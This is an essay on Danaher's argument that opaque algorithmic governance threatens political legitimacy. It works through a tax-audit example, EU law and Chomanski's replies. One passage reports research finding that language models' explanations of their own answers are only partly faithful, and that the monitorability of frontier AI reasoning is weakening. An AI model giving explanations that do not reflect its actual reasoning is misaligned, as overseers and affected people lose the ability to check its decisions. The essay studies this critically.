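# John Danaher's "The Threat of Algocracy" and democratic objections to rule by AI

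## Danaher's argument and the warehouse example

In *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), the philosopher John Danaher argued that a legislature, court or public agency that relies on computer algorithms to make decisions could lose its legitimacy, the property that gives it the right to impose coercive decisions on people. This could happen because citizens may end up unable to understand the decisions or take any real part in making them. Danaher was also pessimistic about finding a solution. He doubted that people should dismantle such systems, or that they could easily preserve a human role while keeping them.

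Most of the debate at the time was about privacy. Danaher calls this the hiddenness concern, the worry that someone collects and uses people's data covertly, without their consent. The European Court of Justice had already taken it up in 2014, when it struck down a directive that made telecoms operators store customer data for up to two years. Danaher focuses on the opacity concern, the worry that the reasoning of these systems is beyond human understanding. A taxpayer who willingly hands over every bank statement has no complaint about covert collection, but she may still have no idea why the tax agency's software picked her for an audit.

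### What algocracy means

Danaher uses "algocracy" for a system of governance in which algorithms gather and organise the data behind decisions, and help to process and share it. This structures and constrains how people inside the system interact with one another, with the data and with the public. Humans may still make the final decisions. Danaher means the term neutrally and thinks algocratic systems can have many good qualities.

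The word "algocracy" comes from the sociologist A. Aneesh, who studied people in India working online for American corporations. No bureaucracy could supervise them directly across continents, and software did much of the organising. Aneesh compared this arrangement with two older ones. Prices structure and constrain what people do in a market, laws and regulations do so in a bureaucracy, and algorithms do so in an algocracy. Real organisations mix the three. For example, a tax office that installs data-mining software is still a bureaucracy.

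Danaher explicitly leaves out the scenario in which computers or artificial agents seize control of government and run it for their own ends. He grants that this may be possible some day, but his subject is more mundane and already exists. His term "algocracy" therefore covers much weaker cases than AI rule, in which an AI system itself holds the authority to make policy or binding public decisions.

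Danaher borrows labels from the debate over military drones to describe how much people do in an algocratic system. At a tax agency with a human in the loop, for example, the software selects targets for audit only when an official asks it to. With a human on the loop, the software runs constantly, sorting through records and issuing recommendations, arrest warrants or court summonses by itself, and officials then choose whether to act on them. With humans out of the loop, the machines do everything.

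These labels describe who can intervene, but not whether that person has a good basis for doing so. Danaher therefore adds a distinction from the legal scholar Tal Zarsky between interpretable systems, whose workings people can explain in ordinary language, and non-interpretable systems, which depend on factors too complex to explain that way. An official with full power to cancel an audit has little basis for deciding whether to cancel it if nobody can tell her why the software proposed it.

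### Being legitimate and being accepted

A state may have the power to jail someone over unpaid tax and still act wrongly in doing so. According to the philosopher David Estlund in *Democratic Authority* (2008), a state has legitimacy when the process that produced its commands makes it permissible for the state to issue and enforce them.

Philosophers disagree about what a process needs to confer that permission. Pure instrumentalists look only at results, so they think a method of catching tax evaders becomes more legitimate as it gets better at achieving its aims. Pure proceduralists think the ideal outcome is hard to know in advance, and they look for merits a procedure has whatever its results, such as letting the people it affects follow what is going on and contribute to it. Danaher holds a mixed view, in which both results and procedural merits count.

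Danaher arrives at a mixed account by testing each pure view on a case it handles badly. Someone who cared only about outcomes might approve of cruelty to a witness if it made the verdict more accurate, while someone who cared only about procedure might approve of a respectful, participatory process that plainly led to a bad decision. He also thinks the line between procedure and outcome is blurry. The witness's suffering, for example, could be a defect of the procedure or one of its outcomes. Someone with a mixed account doesn't have to decide which, because the suffering counts either way.

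The mixed view weakens Danaher's objection to opaque systems. If both results and procedure matter, a government can weigh better tax collection or less biased selection of targets against a system's opacity. Danaher accepts this, which is why he writes of a threat to legitimacy and does not declare every opaque system illegitimate.

Danaher's objection doesn't depend on whether the public is content, so a poll showing that taxpayers like the audit software would not answer it. Stone and Mittelstadt (2024), in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, complain that writers on technology often confuse legitimacy with the belief that an institution is legitimate. That belief can be wrong. People regarded Volkswagen, Wells Fargo and Enron as upstanding companies until their misconduct came out. Stone and Mittelstadt expect this mistake to be more common with automated systems, because people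 grow reluctant to re-examine institutions they deal with every day and because computation seems objective.

### Estlund on rule by those who know best

Danaher models his argument on one that Estlund had constructed in order to reject it. It concerns epistocracy, rule by those who supposedly know best. In Danaher's version it has four steps:

1. There are outcomes, independent of any procedure, against which we ought to judge the legitimacy of public decision-making.
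2. In any society, some group of people has better knowledge of those outcomes than the rest.
3. If such a group exists, procedures are more likely to be legitimate when it has sole or predominant authority.
4. Decision-making is therefore more likely to be legitimate when authority rests with an elite of knowers.

Many democrats would reject the opening claim that political questions have right answers. Estlund thinks the consequences of rejecting it are too hard to accept. People who campaign for civil rights laws usually believe that such laws are just regardless of how a vote goes, and the sceptic has to call that motive confused. Estlund also doesn't want to deny that some people know more than others about what a government should do, since this doesn't require anyone to be infallible.

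He rejects the argument's step from knowledge to power, which he calls the expert/boss fallacy: "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A doctor knows more than her patient, but her right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent, and most people have never consented to their government. Stone and Mittelstadt give a more everyday example. You may be an excellent investor with a friend who spends on impulse. You would make better decisions about your friend's money, but that does not entitle you to make them.

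Estlund blocks the inference by requiring that nobody coerce another without a justification acceptable to all qualified points of view. People who are crazy or vicious, or who think their race has a right to rule others, don't count as qualified, but many people who are merely mistaken do. Even if the pope really does have direct access to God's will, and atheists are therefore wrong, the state still may not coerce them on the basis of Catholic doctrine. Any proposed panel of political experts would face the same kind of reasonable doubt. Estlund had put this difficulty as a question, "Who will know the knowers?", in his 1993 essay *Making truth safe for democracy*.

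Estlund has in mind a small elite with general authority. Lippert-Rasmussen (2012), in *Estlund on Epistocracy*, argues that epistocracy is a much broader idea. The group that knows best might change over time or with the issue. For example, judges' votes could count for more on criminal justice and teachers' votes for more on schools. The group might even contain none of the best-informed individuals, if less knowledgeable people are more willing to listen to and learn from others. He wanted to show that epistocracy need not be elitist or despotic.

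Danaher uses the broader definition more pessimistically. If an arrangement becomes epistocratic whenever we favour some decision-makers because they seem to know better, the worry can arise without a permanent ruling class. Lippert-Rasmussen's groups all consist of people, and Danaher extends the definition to machines, but this is a small extension. A tax agency that defers to software because it spots evasion better than human inspectors is favouring the software for the same kind of reason.

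### From experts to algorithms

The objection that Danaher brings against this favouring is narrower than Estlund's. He sets aside the suspicion that people may reasonably feel towards an elite, and keeps the requirement of publicity: the reasons for public decisions must be open and intelligible to those whom the decisions bind. Human experts can already fall short of it. They may know more than they can tell, or they may be unable to make their reasons clear to everyone else. Danaher thinks algorithms are even likelier to fall short. He also expects the trouble to arrive gradually, as governments adopt software for its speed and accuracy and move by degrees to systems that nobody can follow. Continuing his numbering, the argument runs:

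5. Legitimate decision-making procedures must allow people to participate in them and to comprehend them.
6. Increasing reliance on algocratic systems limits the scope for active participation and comprehension.
7. Reliance on algocratic systems is therefore a threat to legitimate decision-making procedures.

Step 5 is a moral claim that a pure instrumentalist would reject. Step 6 is a claim about where technology and institutions are heading, so evidence can count for or against it. The argument is valid in outline, but step 5 combines two requirements, participation and understanding, and someone might accept only one of them. A citizen can vote on whether to adopt a system she does not understand, or understand a decision in which she had no say. The philosopher Bartek Chomanski later formulated a weaker version of the argument.

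Danaher's requirement also appears to differ from Estlund's. Estlund asks for a justification that all qualified people could accept. Danaher takes this to mean that they must be able to understand the rationale behind the procedure's workings. But people accept many things because of their track record, without understanding how they work.

### The warehouse

Danaher illustrates his fear with Amazon's warehouses. For centuries, people stocked warehouses in ways that anyone could follow, with books in one area and furniture in another, and each group subdivided by genre or alphabet. Some large Amazon warehouses have instead used what the company's observers call a "chaotic storage algorithm". Every item receives a barcode on arrival, and the algorithm assigns it to any free shelf space, so very different products end up side by side. Workers filling an order cannot work out where the items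 are, and have to follow a route that the algorithm plots for them.

The workers know that the system is meant to improve efficiency, and it apparently does, with less waste and faster turnover of stock. But they have no way to find an item without the machine. Danaher describes them as "on the loop", which seems generous, since nothing in his description lets a worker override the route. He compares their position to the "invisible barbed wire" of the technology critic Evgeny Morozov, who worried that people would accept algorithmic guidance for the sake of slimmer waistlines and cleaner air without knowing how it worked.

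Several features of the case do apply to the state. A tax agency could also adopt software because it performs well, reorganise its work around it, and then find that its inspectors can no longer do the job unaided. Going back would be hard, as it would be in the warehouse, where removing the algorithm would leave the goods scattered across the shelves and the workers worse off than before they had it.

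The warehouse illustrates dependence on a machine well, but it is a poor example of reasons that nobody can understand, the point that matters most to the argument. Danaher says that the mechanics are too complex for any one human to follow, but the rule itself is simply to put the item where there is room. People can't keep track because there are too many barcodes and shelves to remember. If someone asks why a kettle sits next to a dictionary, the complete answer is that the space was free. A taxpayer who asks why the software chose her may get no such answer, even from the people who run it.

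The warehouse also differs from a state in that Amazon does not fine or imprison people, and the goods it sorts have no claim to an explanation. Its workers do have less power than their employer, and Stone and Mittelstadt insist that private power needs legitimacy too. But they note that companies hire and fire under laws that a national government has established and legitimated. A state cannot derive its right to command in this way. A warehouse also has a fairly settled measure of success, whereas citizens disagree about what a tax system is for and whom it should pursue. Danaher claims that the same drift towards dependence would do more harm in public decision-making. This claim depends on his moral premise about participation and comprehension, which the warehouse example cannot establish.

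### Would a rough description be enough?

Danaher denies that taxpayers can manage with only a general idea of the system, such as knowing that the software identifies the people most likely to be evading tax, even if warehouse workers can. He argues that respect for citizens as moral equals requires that those whom the state coerces be able to scrutinise and criticise the factors that make the system work, which they cannot do if they are told only that it tends to reach good results. He does not ask for an extremely fine-grained understanding, but he never says how much detail is enough. This is a real weakness, because how demanding premise 5 is depends on it. For many systems, it would be quite feasible to list the main factors behind an audit, but not to explain fully how thousands of variables interact.

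Another objection is that talk of machines distracts from the people behind them. Managers and engineers designed Amazon's system to suit their own aims, and politicians would likewise give specifications to programmers. On this view, the programmers are the real rulers. Danaher concedes that this looks right at first glance, but he replies that even the makers of some systems may stop being able to understand them. Where the makers do understand them, a knowledgeable elite rules, which should not reassure a democrat. A criminal justice case that Stone and Mittelstadt discuss supports this second point. When American courts began to use the COMPAS risk assessment in decisions about pretrial detention, its maker, Northpointe, gained an influence over people's liberty that had previously belonged to the state.

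### Why the systems are opaque

Danaher allows that it may be possible in principle to build systems that people can understand, but he gives three causes that make it exceptionally difficult. One is secrecy, since companies protect their algorithms as trade secrets and governments hide theirs so that nobody can game them. Secrecy doesn't quite fit the category of opacity, because the hidden explanation is one that someone could understand. Legislators could reduce secrecy by changing the law, although powerful interests would resist.

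Machine learning is a deeper cause of opacity. A machine-learning system derives its rules from large sets of data instead of following rules that programmers wrote in advance. Danaher wrote in 2016 that programmers often could not tell exactly why these algorithms produced their outputs, and that making the algorithms more interpretable seemed to involve trade-offs.

That description needs updating, because today's language models will produce a fluent explanation of almost anything, including their own answers. The difficulty is knowing whether the explanation matches what drove the answer. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) tested this by having other models predict a model's behaviour with and without its explanations. The explanations made the predictions more accurate for every model in the main comparison, by between 3.8 and 10.8 percentage points. They therefore contain real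 information about how a model decides, but even for the best models they corrected only roughly a third of the wrong predictions. Scale may not close the gap, since the proprietary models showed no clear trend with size and extra reasoning brought limited improvement.

Results are worse on data in rows and columns, the form many tax records take. According to *Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction* (2026), the models' explanations failed to match the data in 14 of 20 tasks. Some of those explanations may have accurately described bad predictions, so the figure does not measure how often a model's explanation of itself is wrong. But the same tests also found explanations that did not match the models' predictions. A tax agency could use a simpler kind of model to score returns, but it would then face the older trade-off.

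In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, written for the UK AI Security Institute, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report that many of the properties that let people oversee frontier AI systems, partly by reading the systems' written reasoning, are weakening.

This part of Danaher's case therefore holds up, in a changed form. A taxpayer contesting an audit needs the actual reason she was audited, and an explanation that improves predictions on average does not guarantee her that. She also needs to be able to understand the explanation. Danaher notes that for many specialists "interpretable" seems to mean interpretable by people with the right training, which is not enough in politics. Stone and Mittelstadt likewise think that some of the public will remain unable or unwilling to understand these systems, however good the technical methods become.

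The remaining cause is that algorithms rarely work alone. Teams of programmers build each new one on top of existing code, and the useful output comes from many programs interacting. Suppose the tax agency's software uses a fraud score from a bank, and the bank bases that score on a credit agency's records and a commercial program that matches names to addresses. Even a perfect explanation of the tax agency's own software would cover only the last step. If the matching program had confused a taxpayer's name with someone else's, she would learn only that she was audited because her fraud score was high.

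## A tax-audit algorithm: resist it or keep people involved

Danaher repeatedly uses the example of software that selects taxpayers for audit, which is detailed enough to test every response he considers. Suppose a tax agency's software compares each return with bank records and the results of past audits. It gives a café owner's return a risk score of 91 out of 100, and an official writes to tell her she will be audited. The official can see the score, but nobody at the agency can say what pattern produced it.

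The café owner and her score are fictional, and the complete opacity is an assumption. But according to *Error 404*, an article on tax enforcement in the EU, tax administrations there do use machine learning to pick people for audit, and some of their models date back to 2004.

### Resistance

Evgeny Morozov, the critic who wrote of "invisible barbed wire", wants citizens to make a political issue of such systems and to sabotage them. Danaher takes resistance to mean blocking or dismantling them. The café owner could campaign for a ban on the software or try to limit the data it gets by dealing in cash.

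Danaher doubts that resistance could succeed across the whole of government. Devices that collect data are everywhere, and people rely on them so much that they stop noticing what else someone could do with the data. The café's card reader, for example, is convenient for customers but also gives the tax agency evidence. This is a better objection to sabotage than to a ban, because a legislature can order one agency to stop using one program, while the café owner can't get rid of every card reader in town.

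Danaher puts more weight on a moral objection to resisting the software, which is that it does some good. Tax evasion deprives public services of money, and revenue agencies are often short of staff. Human inspectors can miss connections between sets of financial records, which software can search without tiring. He also cites research in which algorithms made better predictions than experts. Much of that research, which goes back to the psychologist Paul Meehl, tested simple statistical formulas that anyone could write down. It suggests that an agency might do well to rely on a formula, but not that the formula has to be impossible to understand.

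Tal Zarsky argues that automation could be fairer, since officials who choose whom to investigate may target ethnic minorities without realising it. Software that limits officials' discretion could protect those groups. Zarsky also suggests that some of the unease about automation comes from a privileged majority that would rather keep human officials, whose biases work in its favour.

Danaher reports this argument without endorsing it. Programmers must translate a task into instructions and then into code, and their biases can enter in the process. He thinks careful designers could filter out some of these biases. The training data can also be biased. If inspectors audited immigrant-owned cafés more often than others, they will have found more evasion there, and software trained on their records may keep sending inspectors to those cafés. *Error 404* lists the Dutch childcare benefits affair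 among scandals that have already occurred. The Dutch tax administration wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud, and its risk model treated foreign nationality as a warning sign.

Even if its software is opaque, an agency can compare audit rates between groups and notice a disparity. It would be harder to tell whether the disparity reflected real differences in evasion or a bad rule, so Zarsky's benefit is possible but not guaranteed. Danaher thinks the possibility of fairer selection and higher revenue makes it worth looking for a way to keep the software while involving people.

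### Human review

The most familiar way to do this is to let a person review and override the software's recommendations. Kate Crawford and Jason Schultz, whose proposal Danaher discusses, would give people three rights. The café owner would receive notice that an algorithm had singled her out, a hearing where she could examine the evidence and the algorithm's logic, and an appeal to an impartial body such as a court.

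Danaher objects that if nobody can explain why a taxpayer scored 91, the reviewer has no reasoning to check. A law could restrict the agency to interpretable software, but that software would be somewhat less accurate, and those who benefit from opacity would oppose the law.

Even if the software were interpretable, taxpayers and courts would turn to experts for help with the explanation, and Danaher doubts that they would have the confidence to challenge the experts. The result would be epistocracy. People already depend on experts to explain much of what governments do, but he regards this as a compromise that we should improve on if we can. He also fears that data mining will widen the gap between those who control large datasets and everyone else.

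Tax audits show a limit of the objection to opaque systems. The official can check the café owner's accounts even though he can't check the score. Her tax bill depends on her invoices and the tax code, and she can dispute his conclusion in court without anyone mentioning the software. The score only determines who is audited. An audit still takes time and accountants' fees, and an honest taxpayer can fairly ask why she was chosen. But the software has less power here than it would if its prediction were the reason for the decision, as when a judge keeps a defendant in jail because of a risk score.

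### The right to review in European law

Danaher's example of a legal right to review was Article 15 of the EU's 1995 Data Protection Directive. It gave people a right not to be subject to decisions that significantly affected them and were based solely on automated processing that evaluated things like their creditworthiness or conduct. People could contract out of this right, and governments could override it if they protected the person's legitimate interests in another way.

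The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which replaced the directive in 2018, keeps the right in Article 22, including the word "solely". It also entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of automated decisions, and a ruling in February 2025 clarified what that involves. The case, summarised in the Court of Justice of the EU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), began when an Austrian phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. Her credit score was actually good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025).

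The court ruled that the firm must describe the procedure it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which of her data it used and how. Handing over the algorithm is not enough, but it may be appropriate to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. A firm that wants to protect trade secrets must show them to a regulator or court, which then decides how much the customer may see.

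This partly settles how much detail an explanation needs, which Danaher left open. The café owner might learn that the agency would have passed over her return if she had claimed €4,000 less for ingredients. Staff can work that out by rerunning the software with different figures, even if they don't understand how it works, so review of an opaque system can still be useful. But the answer doesn't tell her why such a claim is suspicious, which she needs to know to argue that it isn't. It could also show a real evader how to avoid detection. Danielle Citron and Frank Pasquale, writing about credit scores, dismissed the fear of such gaming because they saw no credible evidence for it, but tax evaders have an unusually strong motive.

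It is less clear that the café owner could invoke these rights. An official signed her letter, so the agency might say the decision was not solely automated. The court's 2023 *SCHUFA* judgment had already made that defence harder by holding that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. The agency could still argue that an audit is only an inquiry, with no legal effect until it ends in a bill. The GDPR also lets governments restrict people's rights in order to protect tax collection. The rules may change again. EU governments agreed a position on simplifying data protection law in October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026).

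The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, requires human oversight of any system that it classes as high-risk. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a company cannot get its system out of that class simply by adding a person to the process, even though an official's signature may weaken a claim under the GDPR.

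To the café owner's disadvantage, the Commission's draft also excludes the administrative work of tax authorities, such as non-punitive compliance checks, from the high-risk category for law enforcement. The same software could fall into that category if the agency used it to detect criminal tax fraud. *Error 404*, which discussed an earlier draft of the Act, called this distinction impractical and arbitrary because the two kinds of enforcement increasingly overlap. Rizzo and Hassan (2024) also found it unclear whether the Act's safeguards could effectively extend to tax authorities.

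Even the final guidelines will not be binding, as the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte points out in *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* (2026). The rules for high-risk uses such as law enforcement will not apply until 2 December 2027, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. For now, the café owner's best legal argument comes from the GDPR.

### Enhancing the citizen

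Danaher's other forms of accommodation would improve ordinary people's own abilities so that they don't have to depend on experts. In 2013 he proposed "epistemic enhancement", meaning any biomedical intervention that improves people's capacity to acquire knowledge, including moral knowledge. Drugs or brain implants might help them process more information and dampen emotions that distort their judgment. If everyone had access to these, an elite would find it harder to take over. A treatment that reduced implicit bias would also make it safer to let officials override the software.

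By 2016 Danaher had decided that this would not be enough. He uses the philosopher Nicholas Agar's distinction between modest enhancement, which takes people up to or slightly beyond current human limits, and radical enhancement, which turns them into something posthuman. Modest enhancement could make the café owner as quick as the best statistician alive, but even that statistician can't follow a pattern across billions of data points. Medicine has done little to change this. The brain implants now in human trials mostly aim to restore lost speech or movement.

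### Recording the authorities

"Sousveillance" means watching from below. Its best-known advocate, Steve Mann, wants citizens to turn recording devices on the institutions that monitor them. Someone an institution treats unfairly could then support her testimony with full documentary evidence. Freedom of information laws could also give her access to the institution's internal rules.

The café owner could film the inspector's visit, which would help if he later misreported what he found, but the recording wouldn't show why the software picked her. Danaher objects that such devices collect data but leave their users to make sense of it. Taxpayers might learn more by pooling their information. If a thousand café owners compared letters, they might discover that the agency audits one district far more than another. They could complain politically about that, although none of them would know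 why she was audited.

### Partnership with an algorithm

Danaher next imagines that each citizen has her own data-mining software, in effect a private AI assistant, to help her understand the government's algorithms. He doubts that it would help much. Large organisations control the most useful data, so her assistant would have little to work with. She would also depend on whoever designed it, which brings back the problem of a knowledgeable elite, and she might end up just doing what the assistant told her.

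Danaher's evidence for this last worry comes from chess. After computers overtook the best human players in the late 1990s, people began to play in human-computer teams. Danaher reports, drawing on a 2013 book by the economist Tyler Cowen, that these teams played the best chess in the world, but that top human players could be poor partners because they second-guessed the computer too often. A citizen with an algorithmic partner might likewise do best by deferring to it.

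The chess evidence is out of date, because programs have become far stronger since 2013 and a human partner probably adds little now. If so, the lesson is even harsher, because the human does best not to intervene. But a taxpayer, unlike a chess team, wants to know what is going on as well as to get a good result, and she can stop and ask for an explanation where a chess player would just make the move.

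The assistant that Danaher imagined is now close to an everyday product. The café owner can photograph the agency's letter, ask what it means, which records she needs and how to object, and have the assistant draft the objection. She doesn't have to build anything, although a few companies decide how the assistant behaves. Danaher's point about data still holds, because the assistant has no access to the agency's software or anyone else's return. If she asks why the agency chose her, it can only guess, perhaps very convincingly. The assistant could check the agency's facts against her accounts and give a better answer if the agency had to disclose which data it used and what would have changed the result, as the Court of Justice of the EU suggested for credit checks.

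We would need evidence to know whether assistants lead people to contest more official decisions or just to accept the assistant's advice. Counting successful appeals would not fully answer this, since someone can win an appeal that her assistant wrote and she doesn't understand. Danaher (2019), in *The Ethics of Algorithmic Outsourcing in Everyday Life*, observes that the tools people use to solve personal problems affect which options they see and which choices they feel encouraged to make. An assistant that recommends paying because an appeal would take months has influenced the outcome, even if the advice is good.

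The extended mind thesis, proposed by the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers, might help defend the partnership. It holds that mental processes can extend into the tools people use. On this view, something counts as a memory because of the role it plays, so a folder of old emails that someone regularly consults could be part of her memory. The assistant's grasp of the tax software might then count as the café owner's. Danaher answers that the thesis is too controversial to support the solution to a serious political problem. He also thinks that legitimate participation requires conscious understanding of the reasons for a decision, and someone who uses a calculator does not consciously understand the operations it performs.

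The calculator is an awkward example for Danaher. An accountant who adds up a column on a calculator understands the total because she knows what the figures are and what the total is for. An assistant could help the café owner reach this kind of understanding, if that is what participation requires. If participation requires her to follow every step, hardly anyone understands their tax bill well enough now.

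Danaher also considers building the algorithm into the body, through neural prosthetics or by uploading the mind to a computer. He calls this fanciful and doubts it would solve the problem. An uploaded café owner who thought exactly as before would be just as puzzled by her score. To understand the software, she and everyone else might have to merge with the systems that govern them. It is unclear whether separate individuals would survive this, and respect for individuals was the reason for wanting people to participate.

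### Why Danaher combines review with enhancement

Danaher thinks that none of these remedies is likely to work alone, but that review and enhancement can make up for each other's faults. A right to review could limit the agency to software that at least some experts can understand. Enhancement, in which he includes partnership with machines, could then bring ordinary people up to the experts' level. The café owner would get an explanation she could understand herself, instead of having to take an expert's word for it.

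Danaher remains pessimistic mainly because of the problems with cognitive enhancement. The technology may not arrive in time, or only the rich may be able to afford it. It would also require a large programme of public education, since enhancement alone wouldn't teach people how tax software works. And if even experts can no longer follow the algorithms, raising everyone to expert level would achieve little.

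Danaher is less consistent about the law. In his conclusion he says insisting on review is relatively easy, but earlier he warns that the interests at stake may prevent any rule that allows only understandable systems. The European record supports both remarks. Legislators created a right to review in 1995, but three decades later they left routine tax audits outside the AI Act's high-risk category for law enforcement. AI assistants now give anyone with a phone a weak form of enhancement, without drugs or surgery. But they can only explain what the agency discloses, so the legal half of Danaher's combination has to come first.

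### Freedom without an audit

A right to review helps only people about whom the state has made a decision. In *Freedom in an Age of Algocracy*, Danaher (2020) asks whether algorithmic governance makes people in general more or less free. He recommends judging each case separately, with attention to five mechanisms. Algorithms can make people freer by filtering an overwhelming number of choices and by making some decisions for them. Tax software that fills in most of the café owner's return would make her freer in both ways. But algorithms can also make people less free by undermining rational decision-making, manipulating choices, or subjecting them to what Danaher calls micro-domination.

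Danaher had explained this last idea in a blog post, *Algorithmic Micro-Domination* (2018). In the republican tradition of political philosophy, a person is unfree if she is subject to someone else's arbitrary will, even if that person never interferes. Philip Pettit's example is a contented slave with a kind master. Tom O'Shea, writing about people with disabilities, used "micro-domination" for arbitrary power over many small decisions. Each decision is too minor to take to a tribunal, but together they have a major effect on someone's life.

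Danaher's main example is Janet Vertesi, a Big Data expert who tried to hide her pregnancy from online marketers. She avoided buying baby products by credit card, browsed with the anonymity tool Tor, and unfriended an uncle who had mentioned the pregnancy in a private Facebook message. When her husband went to buy enough gift cards to pay for a pushchair, a sign warned that the shop had to report excessive transactions to the authorities. She would not have had this trouble if she had shopped like everyone else.

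A café owner who hopes to avoid an audit might likewise put off an unusual purchase, or give up a deduction she is entitled to claim, for fear of raising her score. If the agency never contacts her, she has no decision to contest.

Danaher admits that one case proves little, and he leaves open whether the loss of freedom outweighs the gains in efficiency. He thinks that even if the organisations behind the software are the ones who dominate people, the tools help determine how far that domination can extend, and that it may be hard to trace what a system does to any person's instructions. Republicans generally don't regard power as domination when the law properly controls it, and a tax agency does act under the law. But the café owner cannot tell whether the agency is penalising something the law allows, because nobody can tell her what raises the score.

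## The queen's adviser and the decision box: replies to Danaher

Bartek Chomanski agrees that opacity counts against a government's legitimacy, but he thinks good results can outweigh it. In *Legitimacy and automated decisions*, Chomanski (2022) starts from a strict reading of Danaher, on which a decision has no legitimacy unless citizens can understand it and take an informed part in it. He doubts that Danaher fully endorses this view and proposes a weaker premise. If citizens lack understanding and informed participation, that is a prima facie reason to think a decision less legitimate, which other reasons can outweigh. On this premise, a tax agency that used opaque software would owe the public a justification, and the legitimacy of its audits would be a matter of degree.

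### A consultation by helicopter

Chomanski uses a story to challenge the idea that a government could satisfy the weaker premise by publishing its code, avoiding software that even specialists can't follow, and saying that anyone who cares to learn can understand its decisions. The charter of a city called Springfield requires a public consultation before any binding decision. The council advertises the meeting widely and lets anyone attend, but holds it somewhere remote that can be reached only by helicopter. Mr Burns, who is rich, can go, and Cletus, who is poor, can't. The council then changes the law and declares that it has followed the charter.

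Chomanski thinks this would be wrong even if everyone in Springfield had the same income, unless they could all easily afford a helicopter. The council would need a powerful reason for its choice, such as nowhere else being safe. Learning to understand algorithms probably costs more than a helicopter ride, so a government can't call a decision comprehensible just because someone with enough money and time could understand it.

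People also have to want to learn. One vote rarely changes a result, so most voters have little reason to study policy, let alone software. Some cities adopted mapping software so that residents could help with planning, but participation did not rise. Voters have even less reason to study software that scores families for the risk of child abuse, because most never expect to deal with it. The people who do have to deal with it are often the least able to afford the training.

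A government could try teaching only those people. If everyone else voted at random, their votes would cancel out and the informed minority would decide. Chomanski doubts this would work, because schools have a poor record of passing on knowledge and uninformed voters may all lean the same way.

The story leaves out the possibility that Cletus could send somebody else. Most people can't follow the tax code either, and they rely on accountants, journalists and opposition politicians who can. An AI assistant that explains published code also makes it easier for people to examine the code themselves, although it can't make them want to. But a government that relies on such helpers has to check that the people it affects have access to them.

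### Queen Oona and the sage

So far Chomanski seems to agree with Danaher. He then turns from the public to the officials, with five versions of a story in which Queen Oona tries a defendant for a crime that carries a long prison sentence.

In the first version, Oona is an ideal judge. She weighs all the evidence, convicts, and explains her reasons clearly and accurately. In the second, she is more like a real judge. She is harsher when she is hungry, when her polo team has unexpectedly lost, or when the defendant is unattractive. She also wants to please the nobles and enrich her family. Chomanski assumes that her subjects must put up with this if they want any justice.

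In the third version, the flawed queen, Oona, has an adviser, the court sage. The sage looks at the same evidence and says whether she thinks the defendant is guilty and how confident she is, but never explains why. Oona still decides, and independent auditors find her more accurate with the sage's advice than without it. Chomanski thinks this is clearly an improvement.

In the fourth version, experience gives Oona a skill she can't put into words. Some verdicts feel right to her and usually are, and she becomes considerably more accurate than she was with advice alone. In the fifth, the auditors discover that the sage does better alone than she and Oona do together, so Oona defers to the sage whenever they disagree.

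Chomanski stipulates that the deferring queen is as accurate as the skilled one. Each reaches some verdicts she cannot explain. He argues that if we welcome the second queen's skill, we should also welcome the first queen's deference, and so perhaps accept officials who defer to a machine that is reliably more accurate than they are.

Suppose Oona gets 80% of verdicts right alone, 85% with advice and 90% when she defers. In 1,000 trials, she would make 200 mistakes alone, 150 with advice and 100 by deferring. Anyone who wants her to stop deferring and judge alone, so that she can give her own reasons, has to accept 100 more wrong verdicts.

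But a single accuracy figure doesn't show what kind of mistakes she makes. Suppose 800 of the 1,000 defendants are guilty. With advice, her 150 mistakes might be 120 guilty people freed and 30 innocent people imprisoned. When she defers, the 100 mistakes might be 40 guilty people freed and 60 innocent people imprisoned. Deferring would then be more accurate but would imprison twice as many innocent people. Oona could avoid this by convicting only when the sage is very confident, but someone would have to decide how confident is enough, and the auditors' figures can't determine that.

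### Deference and skill

Chomanski says the skilled queen and the deferring queen don't differ in any other respect, but they also differ in how far anyone can hold them responsible. As a monarch, Oona may answer to nobody, so a judge in a democracy is a better example. If a skilled judge's instincts go wrong, the fault is hers and the public can replace her. *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* (2026) argues that officials can bear responsibility only for authority that is genuinely their own, and that otherwise they merely perform it. A judge who signs whatever the sage decides comes close to merely performing it.

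Chomanski could reply that the judge chose to defer, and that the public can blame her for a bad choice of adviser as it would blame a minister. That seems fair, but it makes her answerable for her general policy of deferring to the sage and not for the verdict on this defendant. If the defendant asks why she convicted him, she can say only that the sage is usually right. The skilled judge does no better, since she can tell him only that the verdict felt right.

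A bigger difference appears when many judges defer to the same sage. Human judges have different blind spots, so one judge's harshness before lunch affects only that judge's cases. A sage who advises all of them repeats her mistakes in every court. Human officials can also refuse to take part in an abuse of power. The Regulatory Review's *The Political Limits of Algorithmic Governance* (2025) argues that a liberal state depends on this internal resistance, which comes from conflict among officials with different incentives and judgments. An audit of ordinary trials would not measure how much a country loses when its judges can no longer refuse to convict a ruler's critics.

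### How bad are human judges?

Chomanski's comparison depends on real judges resembling the flawed queen. The famous study behind Oona's hunger found that judges were more lenient just after food breaks. Critics dispute this finding, pointing out that the cases did not come up in random order and that prisoners without lawyers, who tend to do worse, often came last before a break.

Chomanski treats opacity separately from bias, relying on a 2010 review by Jane Goodman-Delahunty and Siegfried Ludwig Sporer. They found that the reasons judges give for their sentences don't reliably indicate what influenced them. In one of the studies, judges setting bail said they had considered the offender's ties to the community, but they had just followed the prosecutor's recommendation. Chomanski concludes that people who object to opaque machines are comparing them with an ideal judge who doesn't exist.

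He is right that the comparison should be with real judges. But a judge's stated reasons are useful even if they don't describe what went on in her head. An appeal court can ask whether those reasons support the verdict, and overturn it if they don't. It can't review the silent sage's verdict this way, because the sage gives no reasons.

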